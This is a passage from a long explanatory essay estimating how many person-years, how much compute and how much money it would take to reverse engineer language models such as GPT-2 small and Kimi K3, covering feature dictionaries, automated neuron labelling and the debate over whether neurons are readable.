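Longer texts take more work to analyze, and current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If fifty words took three hours and the effort grew in proportion to length, 5,000 words would take 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work for one answer. Anthropic says the method will have to improve before it can handle such texts, and suggests that AI might help people interpret the graphs.

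More people can now contribute because Anthropic (2025) released the tracing software for outside researchers to use on open models, with a public interface hosted by Neuronpedia. A label that one person writes for a feature can help the next person who finds that feature in another prompt. But no fixed number of prompts would cover a whole model, so an estimate for complete reverse engineering has to be based on the number of parts in the model.

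### A formula for the total

If a model has N parts, and a person needs t hours to explain one, then

person-years = N × t × k / 2,000

The multiplier k accounts for work beyond the first explanation of each part, mainly checking that explanation and working out how the part interacts with others. Setting k = 1 means explaining each part once, with no further work.

GPT-2 small has 37,008 neurons and attention heads in total. At one hour each, with k = 1, they would take 18.5 person-years. The 30 million features from Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 2,500 person-years at ten minutes each.

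The companies behind most of the strongest models don't publish their dimensions, but some comparable open models are available. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, released in July 2026, that the company reports as scoring close to leading closed models on many benchmarks. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its feed-forward blocks consist of many smaller blocks called experts, and only a few of these run for any given token. It has 93 layers. In 92 of them there are 896 ordinary experts and 2 that run for every token, each with 3,072 neurons. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives the width of the one remaining layer, 33,792 neurons. The total is

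92 × 898 × 3,072 + 33,792 = 253,830,144 neurons

or nearly 7,000 times as many as in GPT-2 small. An hour for each would come to about 127,000 person-years. Only 18 experts per layer run for any one token, so about 2 per cent of the neurons are in use at a time. This makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't shorten the job of explaining it, since other tokens use other experts.

The table applies three different times per part to five networks. The totals are illustrations with k = 1, not published estimates.

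| Network and parts | Number of parts | 1 minute each | 1 hour each | 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: heads and feed-forward blocks | 5,200 | 2 weeks | 2.6 person-years | 260 person-years |
| InceptionV1: neurons | about 10,000 | 1 month | 5 person-years | 500 person-years |
| GPT-2 small: neurons and heads | 37,008 | 4 months | 18.5 person-years | 1,850 person-years |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: transcoder features | 30 million | 250 person-years | 15,000 person-years | 1.5 million person-years |
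| Kimi K3: neurons | 253.8 million | 2,100 person-years | 127,000 person-years | 12.7 million person-years |

A minute per part is roughly how long Cammarata and colleagues took to get the basics of the curve family at a glance, and it might be enough for level 1. An hour per part is a guess at how long someone might need to read examples, write a careful description and run a few tests. A hundred hours per part is about what the curve neurons and the Chinchilla components took. Researchers on both projects tested their explanations and partly worked out how the parts interact, so the hundred-hour column already includes some of the work that k is meant to cover. It still falls short of level 3, since neither project was finished.

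For Kimi K3, going from a glance to a serious study therefore raises the total from about 2,000 person-years to more than 12 million.

### Which parts to count

The estimate depends just as much on which parts are counted. Kimi K3 has 96 attention heads in each of its 93 layers, or 8,928 in all. Describing them at an hour each would take 4.5 person-years. There could be far more features than neurons. At sixteen per neuron, the ratio Goodfire used for GPT-2 small, Kimi K3 would have about 4 billion features, which would take 2 million person-years at an hour each. Nobody knows whether that ratio would be right for such a large model. Just looking at each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters for one second would take about 390,000 person-years.

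Dividing a model into larger parts reduces N but raises t, because a larger part does more and takes longer to explain. This offsets much of the apparent reduction in work. Chinchilla's 13 feed-forward blocks count as 13 parts only because nobody looked inside them. Lieberum and colleagues point out that treating a whole block as one component hides how many neurons are active and what each contributes. A full description of a head in GPT-2 small usually has to cover several unrelated roles.

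A better way to save time is to find parts that are nearly the same. The ten curve detectors run the same algorithm at different angles, so a person who understands one has understood much of the others. In a network made mostly of such families, N would be closer to the number of families than to the number of neurons. This was a large part of the reason for early optimism about InceptionV1. Grouping parts this way saves less time if members of a family differ in ways that matter. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses a neuron in a language model that is active on French text. One participant notes that the model has several French neurons, some of which matter far more than others, and another argues that they can't all be doing the same thing. The label "responds to French" would be correct for each of them but would leave out how they differ.

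### Checking and interactions

The multiplier k is the least certain number in the formula. If a second person repeats every analysis, k is at least 2, but repeating the analysis on the same data may not be enough. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes researchers who found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. In another dataset, different kinds of sentences activated the neuron most. A checker would have had to try several kinds of text to notice this.

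Checking a description also tends to show that it needs more work. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, are among the best-known components of language models. Two participants in the dialogue estimate that replacing these heads with code that does strict induction would recover only 10 to 20 per cent of their effect on performance. The short description is useful, but explaining the rest of the effect would require studying the variants.

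Interactions could add much more. Suppose that each part has d connections that matter, that explaining a connection takes s hours, and that checking a part takes r times as long as explaining it. Then

k = 1 + r + d × s / t

In Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit, the four main components have about ten connections each. If each connection takes fifteen minutes, and each part takes one more hour plus an hour for checking, k is 4.5 hours. GPT-2 small would then take 83 person-years and Kimi K3 about 570,000.

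However, that circuit comes from a model built to have few connections. In an ordinary model, every neuron can influence every neuron in later layers. If each part had 1,000 important connections instead of ten, k would be 252 and Kimi K3 would take 32 million person-years. Nobody has measured how many connections a person would have to understand in a frontier model, so there is no good reason to prefer one of these values.

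The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of parts. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Looking at each pair for one second would take 87 person-years, nearly five times as long as spending an hour on every part. Kimi K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many neurons but about 50 million times as many pairs, so looking at each pair for one second would take more than 4 billion person-years. No one would check every pair, because a computer can discard the weak connections first. The human work on interactions therefore depends almost entirely on how many connections it can safely discard.

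Labeling a model's parts doesn't settle which connections matter. In Chinchilla, one attention head in layer 24 had a far larger effect on the answer than its direct contribution to the output would suggest. Most of its influence is indirect, because it passes information about the correct answer to the heads that choose the answer letter. Lieberum and colleagues also found that the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. Someone who described each component only by what it writes to the output would have misjudged all three.

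The Dallas example shows the same difficulty. Researchers could perfectly label a model's features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals and still not know whether it uses the Texas features to answer "Austin" or answers from memory. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the connections to find out that Haiku does both. Multiplying the time it takes to label one feature by the number of features therefore leaves out the work of finding out how the model uses them.

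### How many people could do the work?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* estimated in April 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's own team had 17 people. The field has grown since then. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in introducing a later interview with Nanda that the number of people involved had gone from a handful to potentially hundreds in about five years. That count is loose and probably includes people working part-time.

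If 300 people worked on nothing else, they could spend an hour on each part of GPT-2 small and finish in about three weeks. At 100 hours per part, they would need six years. Spending ten minutes on each of Haiku's features would take them more than eight years. For Kimi K3, they would need seven years to glance at every neuron and over 400 years to spend an hour on each. With k = 4.5, the job would take 1,900 years.

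At least for the middle estimates, finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the money. If a person-year costs $200,000, spending an hour on each of Kimi K3's neurons would cost about $25 billion. That is a huge sum for a research project, but governments and large companies have spent more on other things. Finishing within a year would take 127,000 people able to do the work, more than 400 times the assumed size of the field. The formula also ignores the time that the few people who already know how to do the work would spend training and supervising new recruits.

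All of this assumes that people do every step themselves, but computers already do some of them. In circuit tracing, computers find the features and draw the graph, and a person only interprets and tests the result.

### What researchers have guessed

Published guesses of the total effort are scarce, and the closest ones concern a much smaller network, InceptionV1. In 2020, the network was described in Distill, the online journal that published the work on it, as having around 10,000 neurons, "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Olah and colleagues imagined spending "thousands of hours" on it, but they meant to encourage people to try, not to estimate the work. If the figure were 5,000 hours, that would allow half an hour per neuron and come to 2.5 person-years.

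At the pace of the curve-detector study, the same 10,000 neurons would take between 250 and 1,000 person-years, so a group of ten would need at least 25 years. The quicker estimate assumed that most neurons would not need to be studied as closely as the curve detectors were. It may be reasonable if the aim is level 1, since the collaboration published a catalogue that sorts all the neurons in the network's first five layers into groups.

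For language models, published arguments mostly concern whether complete understanding is possible, not how long it would take. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says he once thought researchers might find out what every neuron does and how they all fit together. He now thinks this "hasn't really panned out" because models contain too many complications, and he doesn't expect anyone to understand enough of them to give firm guarantees about a model's behaviour. He remains optimistic about less ambitious uses of the same tools. More people working for longer wouldn't obviously change his view, because his doubt is about how much of a model's complexity can be explained at all.

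Hendrycks and Hiscott are even more pessimistic. They don't estimate years, people or cost, but they cite the months spent on Chinchilla as a reason to doubt that such work is practical for large models. Nanda drew a milder conclusion from the same project, becoming somewhat more confident that researchers could learn what they need from small models, where experiments run faster. He also wanted better automatic methods for finding circuits.

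The main argument in Hendrycks and Hiscott's commentary is that a frontier model's terabytes of weights probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A shorter explanation would also leave out rare cases, and dangerous behavior often occurs in those cases.

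This is a strong argument against a short explanation, but complete reverse engineering does not require one. Nobody holds an operating system's entire source code in their head. Programmers look up the part they need and trust that the rest works as documented. People could use an explanation of a neural network in the same way if the network's parts are separate enough to understand one at a time, but the trouble with interactions suggests that they may not be.

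Even a one-sentence description of every neuron in a frontier model would be too much for one person to read. At twenty words per neuron, the descriptions for Kimi K3 would total about 5 billion words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 169 person-years.

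## How much compute would the machine work need?

Language models can now read the examples and write the descriptions, so people no longer have to do most of that work. Compute is still needed to divide the model into parts and to describe them. A model is already divided into neurons, but finding features can take more compute than training the model did.

### Training a dictionary

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give a detailed public account of the process in *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's small open Gemma 2 models. They first ran each model over 4 to 16 billion tokens of text and recorded the activation vector for every token at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward block, and the running vector after both. They then shuffled the vectors and wrote them to disk. Finally, they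 fitted a dictionary to the stored vectors from each place, reading in 4,096 vectors at a time.

Storing the vectors for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues needed the vectors repeatedly to try different settings, and they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

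Google DeepMind (2024) trained dictionaries at every layer of two small models and at a few layers of a third. It reported that the project took over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, or about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of data and found more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

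The next release covered five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times the five models' combined total.

Storage alone would not rule out doing the same for a frontier model. If each vector held 8,000 numbers, recording 8 billion tokens at three places in each of Kimi K3's 93 layers would take about 70 petabytes. Computation is a bigger problem, especially for dictionaries that span several layers, which are the most useful for tracing how parts interact. In a cross-layer transcoder for a 93-layer model, the average feature would write to 47 layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation if done naively.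 Their software skips inactive features, so the computation grows roughly linearly, but they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Two studies in 2024 tested whether dictionaries would work on large commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same proportion.

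At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from one layer of GPT-4. They also fitted a formula for the error that remains once training has converged. If 32 features may be active at a time, it works out as

E(n) ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

where n is the number of features and E is the squared error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average vector. A million features leave an error of about 0.36, and 16 million leave 0.30. If the formula holds that far, a billion would leave 0.25. Halving the part of the error that can shrink takes about 70 times as many features. The other part, 0.20, doesn't shrink however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure that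 this kind of dictionary can't capture. Allowing more active features lowers this floor, but then an explanation of any one token has to mention more of them.

To find out how much the remaining error matters, they replaced the activations in that layer of GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on the older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the layer to zero. Zeroing the running vector is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The loss came from reconstructing just one layer, and no features had yet been replaced with descriptions in words.

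Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as those dictionaries grow. They did, however, reduce the share of "dead" features. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features did not activate once in 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. OpenAI's dictionary was half the size but had more live features, because a different initialisation and an extra training term kept the dead share to 7 per cent.

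### The cost of finding every feature

A dictionary finds common concepts first. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. For hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they then compared how often the name appeared in the training text with whether the concept had its own feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when it appeared about once in every n tokens, where n is the number of live features in the dictionary. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have that chance. The model may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

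Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The number of features in a model therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary trained on it. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the true total and no way to tell when they had reached it, but they thought they were probably orders of magnitude short. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, so the field would need far more efficient algorithms.

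A rough calculation for Kimi K3 supports them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A dictionary has two numbers for every feature and every entry in the vector, so

operations ≈ 6 × (2 × features × vector length) × tokens

With sixteen features per neuron, or about 4 billion in total, vectors of 8,000 numbers, and the 40 billion tokens used for GPT-4's dictionary, training the dictionaries would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 uses roughly 60 billion parameters for each token. If its developers trained it on 30 trillion tokens, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. On rented chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2 an hour, the dictionaries would cost about $21 million and the model's final training run about $15 million. The second figure leaves out staff and failed experiments, and both estimates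 could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Capturing once-in-a-billion concepts would take a billion features in each of the 93 layers, which would cost about $500 million with the same amount of text. But rare features need more text, and Templeton and colleagues suggest increasing it in proportion to the number of features. The GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million live features, so a billion would need about 67 times as much text, which would raise the cost to over $30 billion. Skipping inactive features would reduce that several-fold, but the total would still be hundreds of times the cost of training the model.

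### Automated labelling

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method for describing parts automatically. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. A program finds passages that activate the neuron and shows them to a language model, together with the neuron's activity on each token.
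2. The language model writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. A second model, the simulator, sees the description and some passages, but not the real activity. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the description was no help.

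Most scores were low. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, reports an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Searching the same layer for combinations of neurons that are easier to describe raised the average to 0.718, which is one reason researchers turned from neurons to features. Scores also fell sharply as the model being explained got larger. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, though scores improved when it generated counterexamples and revised its explanations.

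Simulation also took a lot of compute. In tests by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a model simulating a feature's activity on five passages had to read about 24,000 tokens and write 1,600. The group replaced simulation with two yes-or-no tests. In "detection", a model reads the feature's description and picks out the passages that activate it. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Each test required the model to read under 800 tokens and write about 12 for five passages.

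*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) lists prices for a fuller version of this pipeline, with 100 passages in each test. The table scales these prices to a million features.

| Step | Model doing the work | Price per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Write one description each | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 |
| Detection test | Llama 70B | $5,880 |
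| Fuzzing test | Llama 70B | $6,760 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | Llama 70B | $36,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 million |

Testing a description on 100 passages takes about 30 times as much compute as writing it, even with the less compute-intensive tests, fuzzing and detection. Their results don't seem to be worse than those of simulation. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

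Developers can also save money by training smaller models specifically to write and score descriptions, then generating several descriptions of each feature and keeping the best. A program can find which words a feature promotes with a single matrix multiplication, without processing any passages. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form sentences with a structured language for describing patterns, reports about $0.0002 per description with GPT-4o mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. Agents that run experiments and revise their descriptions cost more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports $0.006 per feature, 34 times the price of a single attempt with the same model.

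### The bill for Kimi K3

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. The same job cost $1,300 with its own pipeline using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first row of the next table uses the 13-cent figure. The second uses 1.3 cents, the total of Paulo and colleagues' prices for one description and both yes-or-no tests on 100 passages.

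The third row accounts for AI getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same work would cost about 1/169 as much after two years.

| Price level | Kimi K3's 254 million neurons | 4 billion features |
|---|---|---|
| Methods before 2024 | $34 million | $540 million |
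| 2024 pipeline with both tests | $3.3 million | $52 million |
| The same work at an estimated 2026 price | $19,000 | $310,000 |

The 2026 figures are less certain than the others because Epoch AI measured the fall in prices using benchmark scores, and nobody has measured it for labelling. The price of a particular model can also stay the same. *Semantic Regexes* and the agent study both used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and paid about as much per description as EleutherAI had calculated for it in 2024. The saving comes only when a newer, cheaper model can do the work equally well. A cautious estimate for the neurons is therefore between $19,000 and $3.3 million.

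At the older price, labelling the neurons would have cost more than twice the estimated $15 million for training Kimi K3. At the 2026 price, it would cost about 0.1% of that. Training the feature dictionaries would now cost far more than describing the features in them.

The table leaves out the cost of finding passages to show the labelling model. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens and found that 15 per cent of the features in one of its larger dictionaries never activated, which left no passages to show for those features. Their pipeline uses 40 examples per feature. Collecting 40 for a feature that activates once in a billion tokens would require running the model over 40 billion tokens. For Kimi K3, that would cost about $7,000 at the chip price assumed above, which is affordable even if the search must be repeated several times.

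### What the money buys

For these sums, every part would get a description, which is level 1, but many of the descriptions would be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne, from the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, checked 50 descriptions from EleutherAI's pipeline by hand and rejected 19, or 38 per cent. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activated the feature when its actual function appeared to be promoting certain next words. Three were unclear or too long, and two were false, including one that said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in the letter u. The features came from a small model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, wrote the descriptions. If the same share failed for Kimi K3's neurons, about 96 million descriptions would be faulty.

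The automatic scores would not reliably identify them. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced researchers to describe 27 features using every tool they had, including experiments on the model. The researchers' descriptions averaged 58 per cent on detection, against 85 per cent for the pipeline's. One expert's description, which said that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. The pipeline's description of the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Short, simple descriptions seemed easier for the scoring model to apply, even when they left out part of what the feature does. If so, generating more descriptions and keeping the highest-scoring ones could make the collection less accurate.

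A description can also fit a neuron's activity without explaining its effect on the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by changing the neurons' activity and checking whether the model treated the described concept differently. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model treated the concept. More recent models write better descriptions, but testing only which passages activate a neuron would still not reveal this problem.

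Level 2 requires much more reading. Running the Pythia test, which uses 10,000 passages, on all of Kimi K3's neurons would take 2.5 trillion predictions. If each prediction cost as much as one judgement in the detection test, the total would be about $150 million at 2024 prices, or $900,000 after the estimated 169-fold fall in prices. That covers one attempt, and if Kimi K3 performed as badly as Pythia did, the descriptions would need revising and the whole test would have to be repeated.

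## Could the job be smaller than it looked?

The estimates so far depend on what a model's parts are and how much their meanings are mixed together. If neurons mix unrelated meanings, researchers have to train a dictionary to separate them, and Kimi K3 might then have 4 billion features to explain. If neurons are readable as they stand, researchers can explain the model's 254 million neurons instead, and finding those takes no compute. In 2020 Cammarata helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated meanings, but he now works at Goodfire and argues that they are readable as they stand.

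### Another look at the cat and car neuron

Cammarata's case starts with a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

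The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that other researchers had since invented to help deep layers learn. He judges that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer are easy to interpret.

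He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have a separate neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have been the most tangled.

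This result suggests that a model's design affects how long it takes to explain. Cammarata calls the modified, retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. That is one researcher's judgement, though, and it applies to a different network from the original. When he retrains the original design unchanged, its later layers still come out messy.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

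Cammarata reports something similar in language models. In most current models, a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different jobs, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. They found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

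Many of the odd combinations seem to come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

The percentages depend on how much weak activity the audit counts. A neuron for Donald Trump is also weakly active on MAGA hats and on people around him, and a stricter auditor could count those as separate functions. The tools also make mistakes. One assigned unrelated functions to a neuron that responds to the Titanic, because it analyzed only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata warns that the figures are only a rough guide.

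In 2023, the OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results don't show that neurons have become fifty times as readable, because the earlier project scored GPT-4's short descriptions of neurons in an older model, while the audit used better tools to examine how many jobs a neuron has. Nobody has separated the effects of the new model, the new tools and the new question.

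Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the running vector at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each may be easy to interpret even though none holds the fact alone.

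### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activity into "modes", each doing one job. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

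They ran four tests, which bear on different levels of completeness.

The first was ablation, in which they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts for each token. The model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9 per cent. This doesn't reach any of the three levels, because the remaining neurons still ran on their original weights instead of being replaced by descriptions. But the result means levels 1 and 2 are easier to reach, since a description mainly has to be right about a neuron's strong activity.

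The second test was detection, which concerns level 1. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and described them in words. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is an easy comparison, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. Even 95 per cent may not be enough for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the others, it would raise about fifty false alarms for every real activation, the same kind of error that ruined the Pythia experiment.

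The third test, simulation, comes closest to level 2. The researchers ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activity with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, close to the 77 per cent for the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, although the tests differ. Here, agents did work that had taken a team of researchers for that head. But the 73 per cent applies to ablating a single neuron. Replacing a whole block with descriptions, as Paulo and Belrose did, would combine the errors of thousands of neurons.

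In the last test, a judge model used the descriptions to write new text that should activate the neurons, and the neurons responded more strongly to it than to anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only fitted the examples already found would be unlikely to lead to such text, so the result is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about the neurons themselves.

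### How many neurons does one token need?

The ablation result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds for others. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which has about as many neurons as GPT-2 small, needed 37.9 per cent of them, or about 14,000. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, needed 21.5 per cent, or about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to 6 in Qwen3.

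This matters most for anyone who wants to explain a particular answer. Looking at 14,000 neurons for a minute each would take about six weeks of full-time work. Looking at 286,000 would take 2.4 person-years, and the result would cover one token. A library of finished descriptions would save much of that time, but someone would still have to work out how the active neurons combine.

The 92.2 per cent figure also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In the other experts, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer, or 7.8 per cent. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough.

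Part of the tidiness may come from the router, which chooses experts for each token. An expert's neurons can look selective because they process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. The study doesn't include this check for the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Where the router does most of the sorting, a complete account would also have to explain the router.

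### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be true

Researchers disagreed sharply about the October essay before the companion study appeared. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports all three responses. Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

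Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates what share of neuron poles have one main job that a person could recognise, which is roughly the share that could reach level 1. That estimate could be right even if nobody had described those neurons or knew what the model does with them. Hilton's figure is about how much of the computation researchers understand today, which is closer to level 3.

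A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that explaining a model means describing every neuron and each of its d important connections. If researchers had described 90 per cent of the neurons and none of the connections, then

share explained = 0.9 / (1 + d)

They would have explained 8 per cent of the model if each neuron had ten important connections, but only 0.01 per cent if each had 9,000. An average neuron in Kimi K3 could influence more than 100 million neurons in later layers, so 9,000 important connections is possible, although nobody has measured the number. Hilton didn't arrive at 0.01 per cent this way, and that figure is better read as a judgement than a measurement.

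Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. He says that some readers have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question. Potts's complaint about a hunch has been weaker since November, because the companion study put its descriptions through tests they could have failed. His other complaint still applies to level 3. Nanda's response fits his earlier doubt about how many complications a model contains.

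### What readable neurons would save

If neurons can serve as the parts, most of the saving is in compute. Researchers could describe the neurons directly, without first building feature dictionaries, which could cost from $21 million to more than $30 billion for Kimi K3.

The saving in human time is smaller. At an hour per part, explaining neurons instead of features would cut the total from 2 million person-years to 127,000. If both poles of every neuron needed their own description, the 127,000 would double.

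The small share of neurons that nobody understands could also take longer than all the rest. If 2 to 4 per cent of Kimi K3's neurons fall into this group, there are 5 to 10 million of them. At 100 hours each, about the pace of the curve-detector study, they would take 250,000 to 500,000 person-years. That is more than it would take to spend an hour on every neuron in the model.

Neurons also exist only in the feed-forward blocks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers these blocks fairly tractable already but expects to use other methods for the running vector and for attention. He suggests parameter decomposition for attention.

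### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, rather than its activity as sparse autoencoders do. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the resulting components: they must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a complete language model. It was a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the embeddings. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum:

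W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a simple part that detects one direction in the incoming vector (v) and writes one direction to the output (u). Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The method then works like this:

1. A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token.
2. The program multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1. A part with g = 1 must stay fully on. A part with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.
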